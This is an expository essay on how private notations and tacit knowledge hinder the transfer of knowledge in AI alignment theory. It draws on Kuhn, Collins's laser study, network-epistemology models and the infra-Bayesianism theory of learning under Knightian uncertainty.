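# Private notation and tools in AI alignment theory, and what they cost in knowledge transfer

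## What private notation, private tools and a preparadigmatic field are

A private notation is a set of symbols, definitions and terms that only its inventors and a few close colleagues can use fluently, even if they have published it. Private tools are software or working methods that a group depends on but outsiders cannot obtain or run. Both are common in the theory of AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend. Very small groups in this field often work in mathematical languages they invented. Such a language can help its inventors work faster, but it makes their work hard for others to check, use or continue, especially after the inventors leave.

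The physicist Richard Feynman invented a private notation as a schoolboy, which he describes in his memoir, *Surely You're Joking*. He disliked the usual symbols of trigonometry because "sin" followed by an angle looked to him like a product of four letters, so he drew a sigma with a long arm and put the angle under the arm. He reflected the sigma left to right for the inverse sine, and he replaced dy/dx, where he felt tempted to cancel the d's, with something like an ampersand. He thought his symbols were at least as good as the standard ones. But when he used them without thinking while explaining something to another pupil, the pupil asked what the hell they were, and Feynman eventually gave them up.

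The symbols were rather well designed, though that didn't help the other pupil. In *Mathematical Notations*, a philosophical study of how symbols work, Dirk Schlimm (2024) mentions cancelling the d's as a common mistake of beginners in calculus. He also describes a principle that designers of notation follow everywhere, that related meanings should get related shapes. A sigma and its mirror image follow that principle.

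### What a notation does for its user

Schlimm distinguishes mathematical notations from others by their rules for turning one expression into another. A musical score mainly records a piece, while an equation records a relation and also lets its user rearrange it to learn something that was not obvious at the start.

The most familiar benefit of notation is brevity. Charles Babbage argued in 1830 that a reader can take in a short expression at a glance. Roman numerals are on average about 2.6 times as long as Indo-Arabic ones. A notation can be made shorter by adding basic symbols, which the reader must memorise, or by relying on conventions that do not appear on the page. The expression 3 + 4 × 2 needs no brackets only because its readers already know that multiplication goes first. Schools teach the conventions of public notation, but a newcomer to a private notation has to ask its inventors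 or guess from examples.

A good notation can also make the next step easy to see. In modern logic, B follows from the premises A and A → B. In the notation he published in 1879, the logician Gottlob Frege drew "if A then B" as a small tree with A on a lower branch, so the same inference amounts to cutting off that branch. Schlimm points out that the advantage grows with the length of the formula, because Frege's main connective is always at the far left, while in a modern formula the reader has to search for it.

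A notation can also leave things out. Newton wrote a rate of change as a dot over the letter x, without saying what x changes with respect to. Leibniz wrote dx/dt, which names the second variable and so lets someone replace it with another. For a physicist who only ever differentiates with respect to time, Newton's dot is shorter and better. In a more extreme case, Augustus De Morgan in 1847 wrote the contrary of A as a, and the contrary of a as A, so nobody can write down the difference between a statement and its double negation in his system. Whether the two express the same thought is a real question, which Frege answered differently at different times, and a logician who used only De Morgan's letters could not ask it. The same could happen to a research group that thinks in a single formalism (a system of definitions and rules for stating and proving a subject's claims). Its members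 may not notice which questions they can't express in the formalism, and the outsiders who might notice cannot read it.

Judging such a notation fairly is hard because of what Schlimm calls the problem of familiarity. After people spend a long time learning a notation, it feels natural and others feel clumsy, whatever their merits. In 1880 John Venn, known for Venn diagrams, called Frege's system "cumbrous and inconvenient" while admitting that he had not learned it well enough to work problems in it. An inventor's enthusiasm for their own notation is no better as evidence. Experiments on how efficient notations are in practice are rare, according to Schlimm, so much of the argument relies on anecdotes.

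### Four ways for work to be out of reach

Venn could not work with Frege's system even though it was published. This differs from secrecy, but people who complain about closed research groups tend to confuse the two, along with two other situations.

Work is secret when someone has decided to withhold it. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, adopted a policy of keeping results internal unless there is an explicit decision to release them. Work can also be unpublished only because nobody has found the time to write it up from notebooks or half-finished drafts. Published work may be unreadable to outsiders, as Frege's was to most logicians who had not studied it at length. Some knowledge is tacit, meaning that a practitioner can do or judge something but has not written down how, and perhaps could not. Harry Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge,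 Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, credits the idea of tacit knowledge to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Someone has to decide to release secret work, and unpublished work has to be written up. Unreadable work needs a patient reader or a better explanation. Tacit knowledge seems to require contact with someone who has it, and the best-known evidence for that comes from scientists' attempts to build a laser.

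*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows the spread of a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory first operated early in 1968. Military classification kept it secret for two years. When the laboratory submitted a paper in late 1969, the journal rejected it as not particularly interesting, and most British physicists first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. A formal article followed that June. By the middle of 1970, secrecy and slow publication were no longer obstacles to the laser's spread.

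Yet the article did not enable anyone to build the laser. Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later members of five in North America. Several people he spoke to had tried to work from written sources alone, but nobody had succeeded, even with preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

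Some of the difficulty was deliberate. Scientists who felt they were in competition would answer a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing. Openness did not solve the problem either, because the builders did not know which details mattered. One laboratory's success turned out to depend on the inductance of a transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. In another case, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One group found the job impossible, but two others built working lasers without that precision. One filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and the other, an American laboratory, used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

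It is unclear how far this applies to theory. Collins argued that all knowledge has a tacit part, even in algebra, where no list of rules fully captures how a competent person uses the letter x. But he conceded that he had picked a new experimental field because tacit skill would be easiest to see there, and that in other studies theorists had reported learning mostly from formal publications. Better writing may also leave less to tacit knowledge. A later article on the laser gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and one American laboratory set out to build from it, though it telephoned the authors first. By contrast, Western laboratories needed about twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, and Collins blames missing tacit knowledge for at least part of the delay.

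### A field before its first textbook

In an established field, a private notation is a minor nuisance, because readers can translate it into terms they share. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described what happens in fields without shared terms. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) uses "paradigm" for an achievement that a scientific community accepts as the foundation of its further work. A paradigm supplies problems worth solving and examples of how to solve them. Researchers call a field without a paradigm preparadigmatic.

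Kuhn's main examples of preparadigmatic fields are the study of light before Newton and the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century. There were nearly as many theories of electricity as there were important experimenters, and although most of the experimenters read one another's books, their theories were only loosely alike. Writers on light had no common body of belief to rely on, so each felt he had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Each chose his own supporting observations and wrote as much to answer his rivals as to explain nature.

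Kuhn did not regard this as wasted effort. One school held that electricity was a fluid, a belief that had trouble explaining much of the known evidence on attraction and repulsion. But it also led several members to try bottling the fluid, which resulted in the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Kuhn doubts that anyone exploring casually would have invented it. This is about the best historical argument for letting small groups pursue their own peculiar frameworks, though it helped that other schools could experiment with the jar without first accepting the theory.

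Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar did much to give the study of electricity its first paradigm. According to Kuhn, researchers then no longer had to justify every concept from first principles, because they could leave that to textbook writers. Research moved into short articles that only fellow specialists could read. A textbook is therefore a fair sign that a field has a paradigm, because it means someone can set out the foundations once for everybody and the next generation will start from there.

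Alignment theory, the part of alignment research that proceeds mainly by definition and proof, has not reached that point. Much of it is called agent foundations, which is mathematical research on what agents are and how they reason, decide and learn, done with alignment in view. Typically one or two people set a programme's direction, and only a handful can extend its mathematics. Researchers in one programme study how an agent can learn in a world too complicated for it to model, while those in another study which concepts very different minds would come to share. The field is called "preparadigmatic" because its researchers have no agreed list of problems and no standard results to build on, and they disagree about what a theorem would have to establish to count as progress on safety.

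The label "preparadigmatic" fits imperfectly. Kuhn treated mathematics as an exception because its first paradigms date from prehistory, and alignment theorists write in mathematics. A trained mathematician with enough time can check whether one of their theorems follows from its definitions, but no shared standard settles whether the definitions are the right ones. The order of events also differs from Kuhn's account. His early electricians rebuilt their subject in every book, but they wrote for any interested reader, and papers for specialists came only later, with textbooks to prepare people to read them. Alignment theorists rebuild from the foundations while already writing for specialists, before there is a common textbook to train those specialists.

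### Research debt, interpretive labor and distillation

Chris Olah and Shan Carter gave the resulting backlog a name. Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, compare it to the technical debt of programmers, who can write code quickly now and pay for it in maintenance later. Research debt is the build-up of ideas that nobody has digested and explained well. They list these forms:

- Poor exposition: an important idea has no good explanation, and each reader has to struggle with it alone.
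- Undigested ideas: the idea is still rough, because nobody has yet found the analogies and language that would make it easy.
- Bad abstractions and notation: a field gets stuck with the first formalism anyone developed. An object with extra electrons, for instance, has a "negative" charge.
- Noise: papers appear faster than anyone can filter or summarise them.

New ideas naturally carry some of this debt, as early prototypes do in engineering. Olah and Carter object when authors publish an idea in that state and move on to something else. They add that a few people often hold a much better-developed version of an idea than the public one, partly because such refinements are hard to publish.

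They call the effort of getting an idea across interpretive labor. The person explaining can do most of it or leave most of it to the people trying to understand. When one person writes for many, the writer makes the effort once, but every reader has to make it again. They also express this tradeoff as a small formula. Explaining can still take a lot of time. One of the laser's inventors told Collins that he travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and that the demand for talks halted his development programme for a full year.

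Distillation reduces this debt by reworking research so that others can understand it. (In machine learning, the same word has an unrelated meaning, training one model on another's outputs.) A distiller is someone whose main job this is, either independently or attached to a researcher or team. Olah and Carter argue that a good explanation often transforms the idea and can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, so a field cannot hand the task to people with less skill. Their essay is based on experience and offers no measurements, but the laser study supports them on this point. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the device, and every laboratory that did pass on the skill had a working laser.

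Distillation applies most directly to work that is published but unreadable. It can also help with some unpublished work, if the people who have the better version are willing to talk, but it does nothing about secrecy. Olah and Carter gave two main reasons why so few researchers did it in 2017. Most good researchers found that explaining took time away from new results, and those who wanted to explain for a living had no career path because their colleagues did not count it as research. Olah and Carter thought that scientists liking their work to look difficult was only a minor factor.

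## When a private language pays: costs and models

Whether a group should explain its ideas or keep using its own notation depends partly on how much time each takes. In a footnote to *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter estimate the time needed for N researchers to write up their own ideas and read everyone else's. Each researcher spends an amount of time a on explaining, regardless of the group's size, and an amount b on understanding each colleague. Each person therefore spends about a + bN in total (strictly a + b(N − 1), since nobody has to decipher their own work). The whole group spends about aN + bN², so if it doubles in size, each member spends about twice as long reading and the group spends about four times as long.

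If each researcher can spare T hours for this, some members will stop following the others once the group exceeds about (T − a)/b people. Olah and Carter think that researchers respond by specialising in narrower areas, and that fields fragment when too much work is hard to understand.

A writer can usually lower b by increasing a. But researchers put in a for their own papers and b for other people's, so anyone who skimps on explanation saves their own time but takes up more of their readers', and if everyone does this, everyone is worse off. The size of the audience matters too. Olah's blog posts averaged over 100,000 readers each, and he and Carter point out that saving each reader one second saves about 30 hours in total. A paper in alignment theory may have only a handful of serious readers, so it is much less obvious that a good explanation is worth the trouble.

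### An invented example

Suppose a theory takes 60 hours to learn in its original form and 15 hours once distilled, and distilling it takes 300 hours. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the answer depends on circumstances. Each reader saves 45 hours, so distillation saves time overall once there are seven readers (300/45 is 6.7). The other rows of the table each change one assumption.

| Situation | Hours to distil | Expected hours saved per reader | Readers needed |
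| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The theory lasts and its author is available | 300 | 45 | 7 |
| There is an even chance that another formalism soon replaces it | 300 | 22.5 | 14 |
| The author has left, so the original now takes a reader 150 hours | 300 | 135 | 3 |
| The author has left, and the distiller must first spend 400 hours learning the theory | 700 | 135 | 6 |

The 400 hours has a real counterpart, since one group of readers spent about that long on infra-Bayesianism, a published alignment theory.

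A young formalism with three or four readers falls well short of the first two thresholds. Its inventors can leave it in private notation without being lazy or secretive, because explaining it would take them more time than it would save their colleagues. The later rows describe people who were not there when the inventors made that choice. These people need the explanation more, and producing it takes them more work.

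Even a small chance that the author will leave can make it better to explain a theory now than to wait until it has proved itself. Suppose the theory has three readers now and an even chance of surviving, in which case it will get ten more in a few years. Explaining it now would take an expected 420 hours, counting the author's time and everybody's reading. Waiting, and explaining it only if it survives, would take 405 hours if the author is still around to do it, but 605 if the author has left and a stranger has to learn the theory first. With these numbers, a 7.5% chance that the author leaves is enough to cancel the advantage of waiting. Few small research groups could be more than 92.5% sure that an important member will stay for several years.

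The example leaves out two benefits. A private notation may help its inventors think faster, which is a reason to delay translating it. But Olah and Carter argue that people who can't explain an idea well often don't understand it as well as they could, so the author might also gain from the 300 hours. They also doubt that one textbook writer could clear a field's backlog, because that person would have to divide their energy among too many things. The example's invented figures support this doubt, since ten theories by departed authors, at 700 hours each, would take one stranger nearly four years of full-time work.

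### Why hearing less might help

So far, this report has described isolation as a drawback that a group accepts to save time. Isolation may also help a field, because researchers who constantly hear about one another's work may all settle on the same idea too early.

Much of the vocabulary for this argument comes from the organisation theorist James March. In his paper *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), exploration includes search, experiment and play, while exploitation means refining and using what people already know. Exploitation produces benefits sooner and more reliably, so organisations that learn from experience gradually come to favour it. They can become so practised at an inferior method that a better one looks worse because they are still clumsy at it.

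March built a simple model of how this happens. The world consists of 30 facts, each with the value 1 or −1. Each of 50 people starts with random beliefs about the facts and may have no opinion on some. The organisation has an official set of beliefs, which March calls its code, and it starts out blank. In each period people replace some of their own beliefs with the code's, and the code shifts towards the majority view of the people who are currently more accurate than it is. Nobody checks a belief against the world directly. March ran the simulation 80 times for each set of conditions.

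Learning stops once everyone agrees with the code, which eventually happens whether or not the code is right. Until then, the code can improve only by adopting beliefs that differ from it, and people who conform quickly soon have none to offer. The organisation therefore ends up knowing more when its members conform slowly. A mix of fast and slow learners also does better than a uniform group with the same average speed. Before the group reaches agreement, the slow learners contribute most of the improvement and the fast ones get most of the benefit, so individuals have little incentive to learn slowly.

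A private notation could keep researchers from conforming too quickly, because people who think in their own terms are slow to absorb their field's consensus. But in March's simulations, the best results by far came when people learned slowly from the code and the code adapted quickly to them. A private notation slows both processes, because the group that uses it and the rest of the field have equal trouble learning from each other.

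In March's model, moderate turnover improves the code when newcomers conform quickly. Recruits know less on average than the people they replace, but they help because they are different. The code also retains whatever it has already absorbed from someone who leaves. The finding needs care when applied to a field that keeps losing people, because if a departing theorist's results exist mainly in notes that colleagues cannot read, no such code preserves them.

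The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed that sharing evidence can also lead a group to agree too early. In an example from his 2007 paper, *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, four medical researchers consider a new treatment. They put the probability that it is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they favour, so only the last two test the new one. Suppose the new treatment is better, but each of these two gets mildly discouraging results, which have a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

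If all four researchers hear about both results, even the most optimistic one's estimate falls to 0.46, and they all work on the old treatment. They already know how well it works, and they learn nothing about the new one by working on it, so they never discover their mistake. Two such results will occur together 16% of the time. If the optimist had heard only about her own result, her estimate would have been 0.56 and she would have kept testing the new treatment.

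Zollman ran 10,000 simulations for each of several small groups, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In one network the researchers formed a circle and heard only from their two neighbours, while in another everyone heard from everyone. Researchers in the circle found the better method more often at every group size he tried, because a run of unlucky results reached only the neighbours and somebody elsewhere continued testing. Good results also spread slowly, so the fully connected groups were much faster when they did succeed. Zollman also tested every possible network of six people. Four of the five most reliable were so sparse that removing any one link would have split the group in two.

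David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) found a similar pattern in problems where bad luck plays no part. Models of this kind represent solutions as points on a rugged landscape, where height stands for quality. Simulated problem-solvers, who can see only their immediate surroundings, climb until they reach a peak, which may be a low one, or copy a colleague who stands higher. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) report in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* that Lazer and Friedman compared a fully connected group with one whose members were linked only to those near them, and that the second group did better in the long run. When everyone can see the first decent solution, everyone moves to it and abandons hills they had only begun to climb. Copying improves each person's position at the time, but the group stops searching.

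### When the advantage disappears

Zollman's result depends heavily on how hard the problem is. In his simulations the old method succeeds half the time and the new one 50.1% of the time, and each researcher runs 1,000 trials per round. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) repeated the simulations with a wider range of values. In groups of six, the circle's advantage shrank to about two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time and effectively vanished at 53%.

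Larger groups hardly benefited from sparse communication, even when the two methods were as close in quality as Zollman had made them. With 100 researchers, the circle always found the better method and the fully connected group found it in 99.12% of runs, but the circle needed an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in this model, and it grew when researchers collected less data in each round. They conclude that sparse communication helps only when few people are working on a problem, evidence is scarce, and the competing theories are nearly equally good.

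A defender of isolated groups could reasonably say that this sounds rather like alignment theory. Rosenstock and colleagues urge caution because researchers cannot know in advance how far apart two theories are in quality, which is what they are trying to find out, and because the numbers in such an idealised model do not correspond neatly to anything they could measure. Besides, hiding evidence from researchers does the most harm in a field that has little of it. More researchers or more data would improve reliability with less delay, as would getting some people to test ideas they do not currently favour. In related models where researchers explore more on their own initiative, the well-connected groups do better.

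The value of temporary disagreement does hold up across the models. Zollman (2010) later found that a group could also preserve rival ideas if its members began with strong opinions that were hard to shift. This weakens the case for isolation in particular, because researchers who read everything their rivals write can keep a neglected theory alive just as well if they remain stubborn for a few years.

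### Experiments with people

Simulated researchers follow whatever rule the modeller gives them, so experiments with people are useful. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) arranged participants in eight networks and had them search a two-dimensional map for the most rewarding position. The map was rugged, as in Lazer and Friedman's model, but contrary to that model's result, networks that spread information quickly did better.

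Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, got the opposite result with a different task. Their participants, 144 students according to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, worked in groups of six to develop a virtual remedy for a virus, with 72 trials each. They began with six ingredients and combined them three at a time, which gave 56 possible remedies. Two of these each unlocked a new ingredient, which opened one of two paths, A or B, to further ingredients. After the third step on either path, participants could progress only by combining ingredients from both.

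In the fully connected groups, everyone saw the remedies of all five colleagues after every trial. The partially connected groups consisted of three pairs. Members of a pair saw each other's remedies, and from the 36th trial onwards people occasionally moved between pairs. None of the fully connected groups completed the third step on both paths. Seven of the twelve partially connected groups (58.3%) did, and all seven went on to combine the paths.

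The reason was much as Lazer and Friedman's model would suggest. Participants usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery, so a fully connected group soon committed to one path. It did well at first, but it reached its best remedy after 35 trials on average and never used the other path. The separated pairs were behind during that period, but they overtook the connected groups once contact began if they had happened to take different paths. In three of the five partially connected groups that failed, all the pairs had chosen the same path.

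Derex and Boyd say their results conflict with Mason and Watts's because the two problems were structured differently. On Mason and Watts's map, a participant stuck on a low peak could jump anywhere and might find a better spot by luck. In the remedy task, participants could not make the best remedies until somebody had discovered the ingredients, and starting again on the other path meant accepting worse remedies for a while. Theoretical research seems closer to the remedy task. A mathematician usually cannot reach a theorem before somebody has invented the definitions it needs, and switching to an unfamiliar formalism reduces output for months.

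How people use what they hear also matters. Barkoczi and Galesic could reproduce either result in simulations by changing how individuals learned from others. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, distinguish copying a colleague's solution from collaborating, which means asking, in effect, what the colleague would try next in the same position. In simulated groups of 16, a sparse network was better when people mostly copied and a fully connected one was better when they mostly collaborated. On difficult problems, groups that mostly copied found worse solutions than the same number of individuals working alone.

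On this account, isolation protects a group from copying too early but takes away collaboration, which is probably what a theorist stuck on a problem wants most. It is hard to say which effect matters more in practice. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports an experiment run as a data-science competition. The groups with inefficient communication did better in every trial, both in their best solution and in the average quality of their members' solutions. This task is more realistic than looking for peaks on a map, and the result supports the idea that people can share too much. But participants in a competition all work on the same problem and can compare their scores, neither of which is true of rival programmes in alignment theory.

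### Hearing is not understanding

Most of this research belongs to network epistemology or to related work on group problem-solving. Zollman (2025) describes network epistemology as the study of how a social network's structure influences the way people acquire, pass on and abandon beliefs. In the models and experiments, researchers mostly vary who hears from whom, and they assume that the listener understands. People pass on a count of successes, a position on a map or a list of ingredients, which the recipient can use straight away.

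This assumption matters a great deal for private notation. The few links in a sparse network work, whereas a group with a private notation may publish papers, give talks and answer questions, and still pass on very little that anyone else can use. At first the effects are similar, since in both cases the group develops its own ideas without much interference, but they differ when groups meet. The pairs in the remedy experiment gained their advantage when someone from another pair turned up with ingredients that worked immediately. If the visitor had brought a recipe in symbols that nobody could read, the pairs would have had the disadvantages of isolation without gaining anything from it.

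Derex and Boyd acknowledge that learning from others was easy in their task. Outside the laboratory, they expect small isolated groups to lose more skills and innovate more slowly, so they suppose that some intermediate level of contact works best. Their experiment is therefore good evidence for working separately and then combining results, but it gives little support for using a language that makes results hard to combine. A group that wants to work alone, as MIRI did when it argued for isolation, can do so without a private notation.

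At least one model, in Conor Mayo-Wilson's *Testimonial Norms*, allows for misunderstanding. It compares rules for deciding when to believe what other scientists report. Without miscommunication, most of the rules lead scientists to the truth at about the same speed. When miscommunication is possible, the structure of the community matters. Insular communities, where scientists talk mostly to experts in their own field, make discoveries faster but pass them on less accurately. This model is closer to a small theory group than Zollman's simulations are. It supports both sides of the tradeoff, because talking mainly to one another speeds up the inventors' work but makes what reaches outsiders less accurate.

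### Explaining a framework or solving a shared problem

If groups do have to combine their results eventually, they must decide how much effort to spend on explanation while the field still has no paradigm. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and Thomas Kwa disagree about this. Wentworth advises people in a preparadigmatic field to expect to spend a lot of effort explaining their frames (their basic ways of looking at the subject), tools and strategy. He regards such discussion as a necessary step towards a paradigm, because researchers do not yet have a shared background to rely on.

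Kwa thinks this misunderstands Kuhn. In his view, a paradigm arises when someone's approach solves a problem that people with other approaches also consider important, not when researchers explain their frames to one another until they agree on an average. He would therefore have researchers talk to rival camps mainly to learn which problems those camps care about, then work on those problems with their own frames once the frames are developed enough. He names five clusters of alignment researchers whose judgement of importance could serve as a test.

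Kuhn's text mostly supports Kwa's view. Kuhn writes that paradigms gain their status by being more successful than their competitors at solving a few problems that practitioners have come to recognise as acute. His history of electricity fits this, since Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar did more to unite the early electricians than their answers to one another did. The study of electricity should have had a paradigm earlier if explaining one's frame were enough to create one.

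But Wentworth claims only that explanation is necessary, and the electricians' example does not refute that. Kuhn also assumes, when he writes of problems that practitioners "have come to recognise", that rival schools came to see the same problem. This was relatively easy for the electricians, because the Leyden jar shocked anyone who touched it, whatever they believed about electricity. Alignment theorists have few problems like that. One group may regard a question as central while another regards it as a product of the first group's definitions, and the first group can hardly change the other's mind without explaining those definitions. Kuhn adds that a successful synthesis attracts most of the next generation, and newcomers can only join a programme they can learn.

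Kwa's advice is still useful for deciding what to explain first. A group that follows it needs to state its problem and its answer in terms that rivals understand, but can leave much of the exploratory work that connects the two in private notation. How much it can keep private depends on the kind of answer. A working device like the Leyden jar needs little explanation, but to judge whether a theorem solves an alignment problem, rivals have to understand its definitions well enough to tell whether those definitions describe the problem.

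## Infra-Bayesianism: a published theory that few could read

In August 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began posting infra-Bayesianism, a new theory of learning and decision-making, on internet forums for alignment research. By 2022, even researchers who thought the theory important were struggling to use it. Secrecy cannot explain this, because Kosoy and Appel had published the definitions, theorems and proofs, and had invited people to a group reading where they would answer questions.

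### Learning about a world too complicated to model

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis it has about its environment and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. The usual guarantees that it will end up acting well assume realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses is exactly true. In their first post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Kosoy and Appel (who posts as Diffractor) argue that this assumption must fail for an agent learning about the whole world, because the world contains the agent itself and perhaps other, more complex agents.

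It can fail in much smaller settings too. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each try to learn the other's strategy from the same list of possible strategies. A strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on the list itself. If it isn't, at least one player faces an opponent that none of their hypotheses describes.

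Kosoy and Appel respond by letting a hypothesis describe only part of the environment. One of their examples, for a sequence of bits, is "every other bit is a 0". The remaining bits may follow a pattern too complicated for the learner to represent, but the learner can still find and exploit this regularity. Such a hypothesis allows every probability distribution with the stated property, rather than specifying a single one, and the learner does not judge which is more likely. Economists call this kind of ignorance Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

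If a coin's chance of heads could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, a Bayesian who spread their belief evenly over that range would value a bet that pays 1 on heads at 0.5. An infra-Bayesian agent values the bet at its lowest expected payoff over that range, which is 0.4. The same bet on tails is also worth 0.4 to the agent, because the chance of tails could be that low too. Holding both bets pays 1 however the coin lands, so together they are worth 1, although their separate values add up to only 0.8. With a single probability distribution, the separate values would always add up to the combined value.

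The agent chooses the option with the best worst case. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), Kosoy compares this to imagining an adversary who selects a distribution from the set. The original posts call the adversary Murphy.

The agent can also learn which set to rely on. Suppose its two hypotheses are that the chance of heads stays between 0.4 and 0.6, and that it stays between 0.7 and 0.9. If the second is true, the agent will eventually do about as well as that range guarantees, or better. It doesn't need to find the exact chance, which may change from toss to toss.

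### One definition in two notations

In the original notation a belief is a set B of pairs (m, b), and the value of a payoff f is

E_B(f) = inf { m(f) + b : (m, b) in B }.

Here m is a measure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1, and b is a constant. m(f) is the payoff f averaged according to m, and "inf" means the least value. For the coin, each m gives heads a weight p between 0.4 and 0.6 and gives tails the rest, and b is always 0. If f pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails, then m(f) + b equals p, and the least value is 0.4.

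When every m is a probability distribution and every b is 0, the formula gives what the field of imprecise probability calls the lower expectation of a credal set. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. The term comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, and Peter Walley published a general theory of such sets in 1991. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), models of this type have "a long pedigree".

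So a specialist in imprecise probability already knew everything in the coin example except some of the names. But the full theory includes ideas that would be new to them. nLab, an online mathematics reference, explains in its entry *infra-Bayesianism* that the theory's central objects, infradistributions, generalise credal sets, which generalise probability distributions. *Imprecise Probability I*, a post that explains credal sets through the buying and selling prices of bets, says that its author does not yet fully understand how Kosoy's infradistributions generalise them.

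### What the constant is for

The full theory mostly adds the constant b and measures whose total is not 1. The introduction motivates both with an example in which an agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, the agent earns 1 for naming the side it sees and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says, but if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in.

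Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" whichever side comes up. This is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees at least 0.5. Naming the side that comes up is worth 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

Now suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent updates its picture of each environment and ignores the tails case, either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

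The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by storing in b what the agent would have earned, on average, in the branch that did not happen. Tails had a probability of one half, and the agent would have said "tails", earning 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, so b is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The measure m keeps only the heads branch, with a weight of one half.

| After heads, the agent says | COPY, m(f) + b | REVERSE HEADS, m(f) + b | Worst case |
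| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The totals are the same as before the toss, so the agent keeps to its plan. (A rescaling step then changes the numbers but not their order.) If the agent had mistakenly planned to say "heads" on tails, the constants would be 0 and 0.25, and "heads" would now be the better answer. The agent's best answer therefore depends on what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way. A new reader would have to stop and think about this in any notation.

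The posts generalise further by allowing measures with negative parts, provided b is large enough to offset them. Kosoy and Appel say these measures appear only in intermediate steps, not in final results. But anyone reading the posts in order had to learn about them before reaching anything that looked like an application.

### What was new and what already had a name

Adam Shimi reports in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (2021) that Kosoy and Appel heard of Walley's book, and of related work by the mathematician Shige Peng, only after finishing most of the research. They had rediscovered part of an existing field and coined their own terms along the way.

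The update rule had a precedent as well. In 2022 one of the theory's authors mentioned in a comment that the correct rule "actually does appear in the literature", in a 1993 paper by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. They did not use pairs (m, b), but the result was equivalent. The commenter saw the main novelty as combining imprecise probability with the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, and what follows from doing so. An economist or a statistician would find this guidance very useful, but it was posted among the replies to a job advertisement.

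Infra-Bayesianism offers a method for problems in which somebody predicts the agent's behaviour. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million only if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone. Kosoy and Appel represent each possible prediction as a separate environment and add a rule that an agent who defies the prediction receives an enormous reward, which they call Nirvana. Murphy, the adversary who picks the worst environment for the agent, therefore always picks the one with the correct prediction. The agent then gets $1 million for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. Appel later wrote that the Nirvana rule had begun as a "weird hack" but followed naturally once the mathematics was in its most elegant form.

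| Infra-Bayesian term | Established counterpart | What infra-Bayesianism adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crisp infradistribution | Credal set | Only the name |
| Murphy | The adversary in worst-case decision-making | Only the name |
| Updating a set of pairs (m, b) | Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule of 1993 | A different formulation |
| Infradistribution | Credal set, as a special case | The constant b and measures with other totals |
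| Nirvana trick | None that the authors cite | A way to handle accurate predictors |

### Attempts at explanation, 2021 to 2025

Kosoy and Appel warned readers that their posts contained a "tower of novel concepts" that nobody could take in at one sitting. One admirer called the sequence their favourite work in agent foundations from 2020, but acknowledged saying so "without actually understanding it".

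Shimi's summary came out in January 2021, after Kosoy and Appel had answered all his questions. He thought they were very good at giving intuitions, but he blamed the difficulty on the complexity of the theory and on links to earlier research that they left implicit or mentioned only in passing. His most helpful step was to assume a finite number of outcomes. A measure is then a list of numbers, and a pair (m, b) is the same list with one more number at the end, so linear algebra replaces most of the functional analysis.

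Daniel Filan interviewed Kosoy for his podcast in March 2021 (AXRP 2021) and again in April 2022. For at least one listener, the 2021 interview was the first treatment of the subject they had not given up on. Filan intended it as context for the posts, not as a replacement for them.

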